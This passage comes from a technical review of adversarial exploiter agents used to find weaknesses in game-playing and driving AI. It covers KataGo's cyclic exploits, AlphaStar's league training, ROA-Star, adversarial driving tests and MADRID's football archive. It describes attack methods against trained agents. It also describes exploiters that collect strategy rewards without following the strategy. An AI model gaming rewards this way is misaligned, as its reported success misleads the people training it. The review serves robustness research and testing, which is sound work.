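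Tseng and colleagues tested whether the weakness depends on convolution by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. The program lost 78% of games to a cyclic exploiter at 65,536 visits. The original exploiter, which had never played this program before, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The weakness therefore does not require convolution. A shortage of examples in self-play remains a plausible cause, though a much deeper transformer might do better.

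The exploiters' training also favoured cyclic exploits. All of them used the same method, the same small network design and 600 visits per move, and most started from an exploiter that already used a cyclic attack. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues describe five successful runs that didn't start from a cyclic exploiter. Three of these found exploits that weren't cyclic (the passing exploit, the seki exploit and the gift), and two found cyclic ones (the original cyclic exploit and the atari exploiter's variant). Every exploiter that started from a cyclic one remained cyclic.

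Five runs against different victims are too few to estimate how common each weakness is, and the seki weakness existed only because of a repair. But the runs make it likely that so many cyclic exploits were found in large part because of the choice of starting points. The atari exploiter is the best evidence against this, because it started from a non-cyclic checkpoint and still learned a cyclic exploit, against a victim that had been trained for nine rounds to resist them.

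None of these exploiters used mistakes in the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening sequence. Tseng and colleagues paid the professional Ryan Li to play their transformer program, and he won one game after the program misplayed this opening. Early versions of KataGo had the same problem, which its developer fixed by adding positions from the opening to its training. The exploiters played too badly to take advantage of such a mistake, so a test that relies on them may miss weaknesses that only a strong player can use.

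A tester could count the cyclic variants as one weakness or many. A human who learns to defend against one variant has learned almost enough to defend against them all, but this isn't true of KataGo. The exploiter that won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits won only 5% against victim 9, which had never faced it. Exploiter 9 did better against the December network, winning 36% of games at 4,096 visits.

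### Eighteen times as much computation for attack

Over the nine rounds, training the exploiters took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used to train the victims. Finding a new exploit takes much more compute than training KataGo to resist a known one, partly because the victim has to search before every move in every game used to train the exploiter.

The ratio depends on when Tseng and colleagues chose to stop each run, and they suspect that 420 GPU-days in the fourth round were unnecessary. It also excludes the computation used to train the original victim. With that included, exploiter 9 and all its predecessors took 26% as much computation as victim 9, so an attacker can still defeat the victim using less computation than it took to train.

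Attacks use most of the compute budget, so their starting points matter a good deal. Training the gift exploiter from the early checkpoint took about 1,700 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues could have trained roughly three more like it with the compute they used for the nine exploiters. Those three might not have found new weaknesses, but the nine, each continued from the last, found only variants of the weakness they started with. Tseng and colleagues recommend developing attacks that need less compute and produce a wider variety of exploiters, so that a victim can train against many more of them.

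### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. A larger, stronger design came out that month, but their software couldn't run it without further work. KataGo's developers have since released transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an undated announcement from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports that these networks play much better at about the same speed and misread fewer complicated fights. The announcement gives no results against exploiters.

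The new design alone probably hasn't removed the cyclic weakness, since Tseng and colleagues' transformer did so badly. But that program had never trained on cyclic positions, while KataGo had trained on them for well over a year by May 2024. A fair test would need new exploiters, because old ones tend to fail against networks that have trained on their games, even when a new variant can still beat those networks.

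Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). The match doesn't show that he found an exploit. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin started with a two-stone advantage worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. He won the two games by 4.5 and 11.5 points, so KataGo made up part of the handicap both times.

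## StarCraft II: exploiters inside a training league

Most of the exploiters that beat KataGo trained against a finished program, whereas AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, practised against exploiters throughout its training. StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies to destroy each other's bases. Players see only what is near their own units and make thousands of decisions in a game of about ten minutes. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different buildings and units.

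*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes training AlphaStar in a league, a growing collection of agents that play one another. The training program regularly added a frozen copy of each learning agent, called a player, to the league as a possible opponent. Twelve agents were learning at a time, and the league collected almost 900 players in 44 days. Nine of the twelve were exploiters, and all twelve had the same hardware, so three quarters of the computation went into looking for weaknesses.

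### Main agents and two kinds of exploiter

Three main agents, one for each race, tried to beat every opponent and became the final AlphaStar. Three main exploiters tried to beat the current main agents. Six league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

| Agent | Opponents | When the program saves a copy | When the program resets the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
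| Main exploiter | Current main agents, with some of their past versions while it is losing badly | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
| League exploiter | All past players | When it beats every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After each copy, with a probability of 25% |

Resetting an agent returns its weights to those of a network trained to imitate human players. At AlphaStar's speed of about 50,000 steps a second, 4 billion steps take 22 hours, so each main exploiter restarted at least about 47 times in the 44 days.

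Unlike the exploiters in earlier sections, the main exploiters train against victims that keep learning. When a main exploiter finds a weakness, it joins the league as a player, and the main agents practise against it until the weakness is gone. DeepMind's 2019 announcement of these results, *AlphaStar*, compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing the player's flaws rather than trying to beat everyone.

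When an agent plays past players, it doesn't choose among them equally. Let x be the agent's win rate against a given player. The program picks that player with probability proportional to

f(x) = (1 − x)^p,

where a larger p concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents. Suppose a main agent wins 95% of its games against each of 99 past players, but only 20% against one exploiter. An equal choice would give the exploiter 1% of the games. With p = 2, the exploiter gets 72%. This avoids a problem with the robots trained against large populations of adversaries, which rarely met the most damaging one.

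A new main exploiter may lose nearly every game and so have nothing to learn from. While it wins less than 20% of its games against the current main agents, it plays some games against their earlier versions instead. The program picks these versions using the weight x(1 − x), where x is the exploiter's win rate against a given version. This favours versions that the exploiter beats about half the time.

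### Why resets and human games create variety

An exploiter that never restarted could stay stuck in a local optimum. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it uses them badly at first and loses more games, so training steers it back to ground units long before it learns to use aircraft well.

Vinyals and colleagues trained the human-imitating network on 971,000 games by the top 22% of human players, so it already has some skill with every kind of unit. An exploiter that restarts from this network can develop an air attack as easily as a ground attack, and it loses the habits it learned against an earlier main agent. Training also penalizes agents when their action probabilities differ from the human-imitating network's, which keeps human strategies in use.

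To make the main agents' play more varied, the program also gives them a strategy from a human game, described by the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed and by totals for the whole game. It sometimes rewards main agents for following this strategy, but it rewards exploiters only for winning.

In a test with main agents alone, human data greatly increased playing strength, measured by Elo rating. Agents trained without human data reached 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. Starting from the human-imitating network raised the rating to 1,020, adding the penalty for departing from that network raised it to 1,400, and adding the rewards for following human strategies raised it to 1,540.

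The penalty may also have a drawback, because it discourages strategies that humans would never try. The exploits that beat KataGo without search were of that kind, so a league whose exploiters stay close to human play could leave a main agent open to stranger attacks.

Leagues for simpler games can train without human data. *Strategy Masking* (2025) describes a small league for the bluffing card game Coup, in which a new main exploiter starts from random weights each time the program saves a copy of the main agent.

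AlphaStar's exploiters turned out to be varied. They switched rapidly between mixes of units during training, while the main agents changed more gradually. Vinyals and colleagues also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which player A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in at least 70% of games. About 3 million cycles involved an exploiter, and about 200 involved main agents alone.

Exploiters outnumbered main agents in the league, which partly explains this difference. If each main agent contributed a copy every 2 billion steps, about 285 of the 900 players were main agents. By that estimate, a trio with an exploiter was still roughly 500 times as likely to form a cycle as a trio of only main agents. A single ranking from weakest to strongest would not show most of what the exploiters could do.

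### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the value of exploiters by training three smaller leagues of only Protoss players on a single map. The first had only main agents, the second added main exploiters, and the third added league exploiters as well.

| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance of league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
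| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

The Elo ratings compare the main agents, so they show that practising against exploiters made these agents stronger. A lead of 284 points means winning between 67% and 76% of games, according to two approximate formulas from Vinyals and colleagues. Each kind of exploiter contributed about half of the increase. But the experiments were limited to 10 billion steps, and if that limit applied to each agent separately, the larger leagues also had more training in total.

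The ratings also depend on the test opponents, which included 17 agents trained to follow chosen human strategies, plus the first 20 Protoss main agents and first 20 Protoss league exploiters from a full league. Main agents that had already practised against league exploiters may have had an advantage against them.

Ananda Kumar's *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) shows how much the choice of opponents can matter. He trained agents for the card game Exploding Kittens with several versions of a league. The version that kept fixed outside opponents in training produced the agents that were hardest to beat for outsiders, including a random player, a rule-based program and two language models. But these agents placed 17.7th out of 20 on average against the other trained agents.

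The agents' ranking also depended on how wins were counted. In a tournament among 50 of Ananda Kumar's agents, the agent that won the most games ranked eighth by the number of opponents it beat.

### Why a league's score isn't an agent's exploitability

Relative population performance compares two whole leagues. Suppose leagues A and B each send out one player for a game, without knowing which player the other will send. Each league may choose at random, using whatever probabilities give it the best guaranteed result. A's relative population performance against B is its average win rate when both leagues choose in this way. If P is the table of win rates for A's players against B's, and p and q are the two leagues' equilibrium probabilities, the score is

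pᵀPq = Σ pᵢPᵢⱼqⱼ, summed over every pairing of a player i from A and a player j from B.

For example, suppose A's first player wins 90% of games against B's first player and 30% against B's second, while A's second player wins 30% and 70%. A does best by sending its first player 40% of the time and its second 60%. It then wins 54% of games whichever player B sends, since 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 30% and 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 70% both equal 54%. B can stop A from winning more than that, so A scores 54% and B scores 46%.

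This measures a property of a league, which can change players between games, although Vinyals and colleagues describe it as a measure of exploitability. A league with three players that always play rock, paper and scissors respectively can't score below 50% against any other league, even though each player is as exploitable as possible.

The score also reflects only existing opponents. If league A contains only a rock player and league B only a scissors player, A scores 100%, even though anyone could beat its player with paper. Measuring how exploitable a main agent is would require training a new exploiter against it.

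Adding players to a league can also raise its score against a fixed opposing league, and can't lower it, because the extra players can be left unused. Some of the rise from 6% to 62% may therefore come from the exploiters' own wins. The Elo ratings are better evidence that the main agents improved, though they don't measure exploitability either.

### The missing test of repeated play

AlphaStar's matches against humans also did not directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play, as Vinyals and colleagues note. It was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players with all three races on Battle.net, the game's official online service. But it used anonymous accounts, so opponents couldn't study it and return with a plan.

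There is some evidence that AlphaStar was exploitable. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that some top players easily beat AlphaStar in the published games with uncommon strategies. One was the cannon rush, in which a player builds defensive cannons next to the opponent's base early in the game. AlphaStar seldom scouted its opponents well enough to see such attacks coming.

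Vinyals and colleagues thought the main agents became more robust during training for two reasons. The main agents did increasingly well against the 17 agents with chosen human strategies, which had not taken part in the league, and the main exploiters became less successful over time. But, as with Solly, the Liar's Poker agent, the exploiters may have failed to keep up, since each trained for at most about 22 hours before a reset.

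A fresh test matters because the highest-rated agent in a league can still be vulnerable to new exploiters. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes freezing the highest-rated agent from a league for the fighting game Street Fighter and training new exploiters against it until they stopped improving. The exploiters succeeded about 94% of the time, although league training had made the agent somewhat more robust than the agent training started from.

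League training did much better in a task where six agents share a resource and an exploiter tries to take more than its share. *Learning to Contest* (2026) compares agents trained against one fixed opponent that is always greedy with agents trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters. On a measure where an unprotected group scores 6, a best response scored 1.90 to 2.24 against agents trained with the fixed opponent and only 1.20 to 1.51 against those trained with the pool. But the comparison changes both the number of opponents and whether they learn, so it can't show how much a pool of exploiters improves on a single learned exploiter.

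### A smaller league that settled on early rushes

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league with far less computation in *TStarBot-X*. Their system generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. Their league had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, all trained to play Zerg on a single map.

The main agent kept improving, but in several repetitions it settled within days on one of two early attacks, either a rush with small, fast units called Zerglings or a push with sturdier ones called Roaches. The whole league, exploiters included, used only a few kinds of unit.

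Part of the problem was resetting exploiters to the human-imitating network, which had worked for AlphaStar. Giving each exploiter as many steps between resets as in AlphaStar's league would have taken more than ten days. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly catch up with a main agent that had been training continuously. They also had more to learn after each reset, because the human-imitating network was weaker than AlphaStar's.

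Han and colleagues responded by changing which networks exploiters started from and when they restarted. They retrained the human-imitating network on six smaller sets of human games, each featuring a particular unit or strategy. One set featured the Mutalisk, a flying unit, and another featured the worker rush, an early attack with the units that normally gather resources. Exploiters that started from these six networks used different strategies from the outset.

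The program also continues training old exploiters that still have some success. At the end of each training period of about 12 hours, it considers earlier exploiters that win between 20% and 50% of their games against the current main agent, and selects the one closest to 50% to train in the next period. Only the newest version on each line of descent is eligible. If none qualifies, the exploiter returns to its original starting network.

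This rule is a compromise between restarting and continuing. An exploiter that wins just under 50% of its games probably has a good strategy that needs more work, so it gets more time. One that already wins most of its games stays in the league for the main agent to practise against, while the next exploiter can look for a different strategy. Han and colleagues also tried always continuing from the most successful exploiter, but this could fill the league with strong versions of the same strategy.

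To test the changes, the researchers trained the original and the diversified league for seven days each on the same total hardware. The original league had four exploiters with 16 GPUs each, and the diversified league had eight exploiters with eight GPUs each. By the last day, the exploiters in the diversified league were using a much wider range of units, upgrades and buildings.

Han and colleagues found that the diversified league had only slightly higher relative population performance as a whole, but clearly higher performance when they compared only the main agents. This suggests that varied exploiters can be better training partners even if they aren't much stronger. The experiment can't show whether the different starting points, the larger number of exploiters or the rule for continuing them made the difference. Han and colleagues also tested the main agents against existing players,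 not new exploiters.

A longer run of 57 days produced 583 players, including 452 exploiters. On the last day, the main agent won more than half its games against all of them except a few recent exploiters. The exploiters were therefore still finding weaknesses, whereas AlphaStar's main exploiters had rarely kept pace with its main agents.

The main agent also won 35 of 36 games against four expert human players. Two of them, ranked one level below Grandmaster, played 11 and 13 games without winning any. Factors other than the varied exploiters contributed to this success. Han and colleagues also gave the main agent hand-written advice for a few situations, and in the last 15 days they added a penalty for straying too far from its previous version. In the shorter tests, that penalty improved performance substantially more than the varied exploiters did. The agent could also see parts of the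 map without moving a camera, while the final AlphaStar had to move one.

### Telling exploiters which strategy to use

When Huang and colleagues trained their own copy of AlphaStar, they too found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. To fix this, their system, ROA-Star, gave most exploiters a particular strategy to follow, so that they no longer had to search the whole space of strategies.

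They collected 193 varied strategies from human games and, for each one, kept a running record of the main agent's win rate with it and of how far the agent's actual play strayed from it. These records determined the goals of two new kinds of exploiter.

- Exploitative exploiters start as copies of the current main agent and follow one of the strategies with which it wins most. They refine the details of play, such as controlling units in battle.
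- Explorative exploiters start from the human-imitating network and follow one of the strategies that the main agent carries out least faithfully. They look for weaknesses against plans that the main agent has hardly practised.

An exploiter keeps the same strategy until its next reset. At each reset, the program makes it exploitative with 30% probability, explorative with 50%, or free to choose its own strategy with 20%.

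AlphaStar rewards an agent for following a human strategy by counting how many changes would turn its sequence of buildings and units into the intended one, with fewer changes earning more reward. Huang and colleagues found that an exploiter could earn much of this reward without following the strategy, by producing the common units and skipping the crucial ones. Their version rewards each correct item only until the first mistake, and training then makes the exploiter more likely to produce the item it missed.

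They tested this on six rarely practised strategies, each requiring 16 to 20 items in order. After 400 million steps, exploiters with the new reward produced the last item correctly 50% to 80% of the time once they had completed everything before it. With AlphaStar's reward, the figure was zero for all six.

Huang and colleagues then compared main agents that had each trained for five days against a different set of exploiters. The copy of AlphaStar, whose exploiters had no assigned strategies, won 6% of games in its worst matchup against another main agent. This figure rose to 12% when most exploiters were given randomly chosen strategies, and to 21% with the two new kinds of exploiter. Assigning strategies evidently helped, and using the main agent's record to choose them helped further.

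The full ROA-Star always won at least 50% in this comparison, but it also included training to predict the opponent's strategy and a reward for scouting. Adding only these two features to the copy of AlphaStar gave a lowest win rate of 19%. The new exploiters and the better scouting therefore achieved much more together than separately, perhaps because an agent gains little from knowing many counter-strategies if it can't tell which one it needs.

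After ten days, Huang and colleagues tested both main agents against every player from both leagues. The copy of AlphaStar won 70.2% of its games on average but only 1% against its worst opponent. ROA-Star won 84.1% on average and 44% against its worst opponent. In relative population performance, the AlphaStar copy's league scored 22% and ROA-Star's league scored 78%.

An existing player could thus beat the copy of AlphaStar in 99% of games, even though the exploiters in the copy's own league were struggling. A main agent isn't necessarily robust just because its league's exploiters become less successful. No player in either league won more than 56% of games against ROA-Star, but a new exploiter trained against the finished agent might do better.

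ROA-Star's exploiters were also more varied than exploiters without assigned strategies. Huang and colleagues described each exploiter by the units and technologies it used in 100 games against a common opponent, then calculated a diversity score from how similar the descriptions were. ROA-Star's exploiters scored 0.229, compared with 0.002 for those without assigned strategies. For two exploiters with similarity s, this kind of score is 1 − s², which ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. In a larger group, one pair of near-duplicates can bring the score close to zero however varied the others are, so the ratio of the two scores exaggerates the difference in variety.

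Huang and colleagues also ran a version of the repeated test that was never run on AlphaStar. Three professional players each played 20 games against ROA-Star after it had trained for 50 days. The players could watch recordings of their games and had a week's break halfway through to plan new strategies. ROA-Star drew 10–10 with two of them and beat the third 12–8.

The agent led all three players at the start, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it. Huang and colleagues conclude that no player found a strategy that could beat it consistently. This result is encouraging, but the falling win rate suggests that the players were finding weaknesses. They also had little time to perfect an exploit in 20 games, whereas the exploiters that beat KataGo played far more games than any human could.

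### Making each exploiter cheaper

Leagues constantly need new exploiters, so training each one faster can free computation for more of them. *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024) speeds up training by using the victim's own estimate of how the game is going. An ordinary exploiter is rewarded only at the end of the game, based on whether it won. A Minimax Exploiter also gets a small reward after each action, which is larger when the victim's estimate of its own prospects is worse.

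Let r be the ordinary reward for an action, s′ the state that follows it, and Q(s′, b) the victim's estimate of its own future reward if it replies with action b. The exploiter's new reward is

r − αγ · max Q(s′, b), with the maximum taken over the victim's possible replies b.

As before, γ is the discount factor, and α sets the weight of the victim's evaluation. In a zero-sum game, a position that is bad for the victim is good for the exploiter, so the extra term gives the exploiter immediate feedback on each action. Bairamian and colleagues also subtract a constant to keep this term from being positive, because otherwise an exploiter could keep collecting reward without finishing the game.

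The victim's estimates are unreliable in exactly the positions an exploiter tries to reach. For example, a reward based on KataGo's estimates would have discouraged the cyclic exploiter until shortly before it won. The method may therefore favour weaknesses that show up in the victim's estimates once it is in trouble, which would make it poor at finding blind spots.

Keeping α small limits this problem. In Connect 4, Bairamian and colleagues used an opponent that looked only three moves ahead. An exploiter that relied entirely on this opponent's evaluations failed to learn, but one that gave them a weight of 0.01 learned much faster than an ordinary exploiter.

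Their largest experiment used For Honor, a commercial fighting game. The league had one main agent and one exploiter at a time, and each new exploiter started from random weights. An exploiter counted as successful once it won 85% of its duels against a frozen main agent. In 24 hours, the league with Minimax Exploiters produced 11 successful exploiters on each of three seeds. Leagues with aggressive exploiters, rewarded for landing hits, or defensive exploiters, penalized for taking them, produced at most nine. Leagues with ordinary exploiters produced fewer still.

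In a 100-hour run, the lead over ordinary exploiters was 16 to 13. These counts also depend on the main agent, because a new exploiter can start only after the main agent has learned to beat the earlier ones.

Bairamian and colleagues then played the best main agent from each league against the others, with 1,000 duels per pair. The agent trained with Minimax Exploiters won 80% of its duels against the one trained with ordinary exploiters, 70% against the one trained with defensive exploiters and 66% against the one trained with aggressive exploiters.

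A larger number of successful exploiters didn't always produce a better main agent. The league with defensive exploiters produced more of them than the league with ordinary exploiters, but its main agent won only 33% of duels against the other league's main agent. The defensive exploiters may have kept finding similar weaknesses, or may have prepared the main agent poorly for opponents that attack. Bairamian and colleagues didn't measure how much the exploiters differed or try a league that mixed the four kinds.

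## Driving and football: naming the kinds of failure in advance

ROA-Star's exploiters became more varied once each had a particular strategy to follow. A tester can also assign each exploiter a kind of failure to cause. Driving suits this approach because people already have names for the ways a car can crash. But in driving, unlike in Go and StarCraft II, an exploiter can cause a crash that isn't the victim's fault.

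### Accidents that are the victim's fault

An exploiter that earns a reward for every crash will probably learn to ram the victim, which reveals little about how well the victim drives. In *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2021) designed a reward to discourage this. Their exploiter controls up to three cars in a simulator, and the victim drives among them and other traffic. The cars share one policy and cooperate, so the team is a single exploiter, not a population.

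Each car can speed up, slow down, change lanes left or right, or carry on as it is. The exploiter earns 10 points when the victim hits another vehicle. It loses 10.5 points when one of its cars changes lanes, or speeds up or brakes too sharply. One such action loses more points than a crash earns, so the exploiter does best by driving calmly and waiting for the victim to make a mistake. A small extra reward based on distance speeds up training.

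This is only a rough test of fault because it penalizes a gentle lane change as heavily as a dangerous one. The exploiter therefore has little incentive to find victims that can't cope with ordinary lane changes. A more direct test would replay each crash with a careful driver in the victim's place. If that driver crashes too, the original crash is poor evidence of a flaw in the victim.

On a four-lane highway, one exploiter car made D3QN, a victim trained by reinforcement learning, crash in 13.64% of games. Two exploiter cars raised the rate to 27.75%, and three raised it to 58.24%. A victim trained with PPO crashed in only 2% to 4% of games.

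With two cars, one exploiter caused two different kinds of accident. In some games, its cars drove in front of D3QN and beside it, and D3QN crashed while trying to overtake between them. In others, its cars occupied the next lane while D3QN was following another vehicle, and D3QN failed to slow down and hit the vehicle ahead. Which accident the exploiter tried to cause depended on where the vehicles started, so a single training run had produced a switching exploiter.

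Liu and colleagues think their exploiter could find varied accidents because the reward doesn't specify how the victim should crash. Most earlier attacks rewarded one type of direct collision. Liu and colleagues argue such attacks add little to a test, because the tester can predict the accident before running the experiment.

### One reward for each type of accident

*AED* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach, although two of its authors had worked on the earlier method. It names three types of accident in advance: a crash while the victim changes lanes to the left, a crash while it changes lanes to the right, and a rear-end collision. The language model GPT-4o describes each type, including when the victim is to blame, and writes candidate rewards for it in code. The researchers train adversaries on six candidates, and a person watches videos of the results and picks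 the best reward.

They compared AED with VDARS, which appears to be the published version of Liu and colleagues' method. VDARS uses the same hand-made reward in every run and changes only the seed, so the comparison is direct evidence on whether exploiters should differ in objective or only in seed. The table shows how often each method caused each type of accident when the adversary controlled two cars, counting only accidents that were the victim's fault. VI and RVI are victims that plan with a simplified model of the road.

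| Road and victim | VDARS: left | VDARS: right | VDARS: rear | AED: left | AED: right | AED: rear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, VI | 34% | 40% | 2% | 100% | 95% | 61% |
| Highway, RVI | 62% | 11% | 1% | 100% | 88% | 64% |
| Highway, D3QN | 26% | 0% | 2% | 90% | 100% | 31% |
| Roundabout, VI | 3% | 11% | 6% | 7% | 11% | 7% |
| Roundabout, RVI | 2% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 11% | 3% |
| Roundabout, D3QN | 1% | 1% | 5% | 9% | 4% | 22% |

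AED did far better than VDARS on the highway. The D3QN victim always crashed while changing lanes to the right against the AED adversary trained to cause that accident, and never did against VDARS. The results were closer at the roundabout, where VDARS sometimes did better, as with rear-end collisions by RVI.

Qiu and colleagues also scored how many types each method discovered in three runs. The most common type in the first run counted as one. For each later run, they ignored the types already counted, took the most common one that remained, and added its share of that run's accidents. AED scored at or near the maximum of three in every setting, while VDARS typically scored between one and two.

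This score favours runs that specialize. If every run of a method causes all three types equally often, the method scores 1 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1.67, whereas three runs that each cause a different single type score 3. Going by the average rates, VDARS caused all three types at least occasionally in 9 of the 12 combinations of road, victim and number of cars, and AED did so in 11. The two methods therefore differ much less in coverage than in score. But a type that occurs in 2% of games is easy to overlook, and AED made such rare accidents common enough to study.

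Comparing success rates also needs care, because an AED adversary specializes in one type of accident, while a VDARS adversary may cause any of them. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the three VDARS rates sum, within rounding, to the overall rate that Liu and colleagues reported in 2021. For VI on the highway, they sum to 76.08%. AED's 100% for left lane changes still raises the bound, but by 24 points, not the 66 suggested by comparing left lane changes alone. Against RVI at the roundabout, VDARS caused accidents in 27.81% of games, compared with 10.56% for AED's best specialist. That specialist may have caused other accidents too, but Qiu and colleagues report only its rate for the intended type.

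The twelfth combination is D3QN at the roundabout with three adversary cars. Liu and colleagues had reported a success rate of 20.75% there, but Qiu and colleagues list zero for all three types. The zeros are probably a mistake, unless the later version of the method was much worse in this one case.

AED had two further advantages. It trained its adversaries to cause the same three types of accident that the comparison counted, whereas VDARS had no such targets. It also trained many candidate adversaries before settling on its rewards, so it used more computation than three training runs with the final rewards would need. The results show that a tester who wants particular accidents should train adversaries to cause them, but they don't show that AED would find more kinds of accident that nobody had listed in advance.

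The three names also suited this simulator unusually well. The VDARS rates add up to the earlier totals, so its accidents all seem to have fallen under one of the three names. A car with only five actions is either changing lanes to the left, changing lanes to the right or staying in its lane when it crashes. Naming types in advance would miss more kinds of accident on a real road, with pedestrians, traffic lights and parked cars.

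### Keeping each adversary to its own accident

Rewarding an adversary for one type of accident doesn't guarantee that it will cause that type. With three cars against D3QN on the highway, the adversary trained to cause left lane-change crashes did so in only 36.67% of the recorded cases. Rear-end collisions made up 1%, and in the remaining 62.33% the victim was not at fault.

Qiu and colleagues correct for this with a second reward learned from examples. They form pairs of recorded games, one with the intended accident and the victim at fault, and the other with either a different type of accident or a blameless victim. A network gives each recording a total score R. The probability it assigns to the first recording being the better example is

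P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If the scores are equal, P is 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make P as high as possible for the correct recording in each pair. The researchers then trained the adversary again with both rewards, and in this example the share of intended accidents rose to 88.89%.

The correction helped much less with right lane changes by the same victim, where the rate rose only from 11.11% to 12.22%. The first adversary had rarely caused that accident, so the network probably had few good examples of it. The correction also makes each adversary narrower, because it treats other types of accident as failures even when the victim is to blame, so training would not reinforce a new kind of crash if the adversary found one.

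### Searching for failure and variety together

A tester can instead look for variety without naming any types. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) does this with a program called INDAGO-Nexus. The program looks for failures by changing the victim's starting situation, such as the layout of a car park, rather than by training an exploiter.

INDAGO-Nexus gives each situation two scores. The first is the probability of failure, predicted by a small neural network that learned from records of the victim's training. The second is how different the situation is from those already chosen. Neither score requires running the simulator, so the program can compare thousands of situations with little computation before trying the most promising ones on the victim.

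INDAGO-Nexus keeps every situation that no other situation beats on both scores, so it doesn't need a weight to add the scores together, like the λ on a novelty reward. Suppose situation A has a failure probability of 0.9 and a difference score of 2, B has 0.8 and 5, and C has 0.7 and 4. B beats C on both scores, so the program drops C. It keeps A and B, since A is more likely to cause a failure and B is more unusual. The program repeatedly combines and alters the better situations, then picks one from the final set, which may be the one most likely to cause a failure or a compromise between the two scores.

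Bartlett and colleagues compared this with INDAGO, an earlier program that looks only for likely failures. To count the kinds of failure, they recorded what the victim did in each failure and used a program to group similar recordings. The results are medians over 50 repetitions.

- Parking: INDAGO-Nexus found 10 failures of 7 kinds, and INDAGO found 14.5 failures of 5 kinds.
- A self-driving car on a track: INDAGO-Nexus found 5.5 kinds, and INDAGO found 3. The results varied widely between repetitions.
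- A walking humanoid: each program found one kind.

In the parking test, searching for variety found fewer failures but more kinds of them. The humanoid test shows that searching for variety doesn't help much when any failure is hard to find.

No single way of balancing the two scores worked best. In parking, choosing a compromise gave about 7 kinds of failure, while choosing the most likely failure gave 3 or 4. For the car, choosing the most likely failure did slightly better, with 6 kinds compared with 5 or 5.5.

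In the car test, the victim's behaviour varied much more in the failures INDAGO-Nexus found than in those INDAGO found, even though the starting situations were no more varied by Bartlett and colleagues' measure. The groups have no names, so someone still has to watch the recordings to learn what went wrong. Some failures may also have been unavoidable, because the count includes every situation in which the victim crashed, fell or missed its goal, even if no other agent could have done better.

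### An archive of football situations

In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) handle unavoidable failures better. They tested TiZero, an agent trained for 45 days to play 11-a-side football in the Google Research Football simulator. Their method, MADRID, places the players and the ball on the pitch, starts play, and compares TiZero's performance with another agent's from the same position.

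The other agents, called reference policies, are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three bots built into the simulator. Let V(a, b) be the average result when agent a plays agent b from a given starting position. A goal for a counts as 1, a goal against it as −1, and no goal as 0. Play stops at the first goal or after 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match. TiZero's regret relative to reference policy r is

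V(r, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero).

If r usually scores against TiZero from a position where TiZero can't score against itself, the regret is close to 1. If r scores where TiZero would concede, the regret is close to 2. If both would concede, it is −1 − (−1) = 0, so a hopeless position doesn't count as a mistake. Comparing r with TiZero in this way is much like replaying a car crash with another driver. Like an exploiter's winnings, the regret is a lower bound. TiZero could improve by at least that much from the position.

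MADRID stores its results in an archive, a grid in which each cell keeps the worst failure found so far for one kind of situation. Samvelyan and colleagues divided the pitch into 160 areas by the position of the ball and kept a separate grid for each of the 51 reference policies, giving 8,160 cells. The search repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored situation and its reference policy.
2. Move the players and the ball by small random amounts.
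3. Estimate TiZero's regret in the new situation from four repetitions.
4. Store the new situation if its cell is empty or holds one with lower regret.

Quality-diversity methods like this one look for a strong example of each kind instead of the single strongest example. A situation near TiZero's own goal doesn't compete with one near the other goal, so the search can't fill the archive with variations of one exploit in one place. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes how attacks on language models can use archives too.

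Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler searches, one random and one they call targeted. The random search gave an average regret slightly below zero, since TiZero is usually the stronger player. The targeted search kept an archive but generated every new situation from scratch. It did about as well as MADRID at first, then fell behind because MADRID could build on situations that had already caused TiZero trouble. In about 90% of the situations MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero, and in about 70%, it scored against TiZero.

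Luck probably inflates these figures somewhat, just as it inflates the highest of several exploiters' scores. Suppose that from some position each side scores first a quarter of the time, whichever policy is playing, so the true regret is zero. An estimate from four repetitions then has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the search tries a hundred such positions for one cell, the highest estimate will be about 1.25. The targeted search also has this bias, so comparing against it is fairer than comparing against random situations, which involved no selection.

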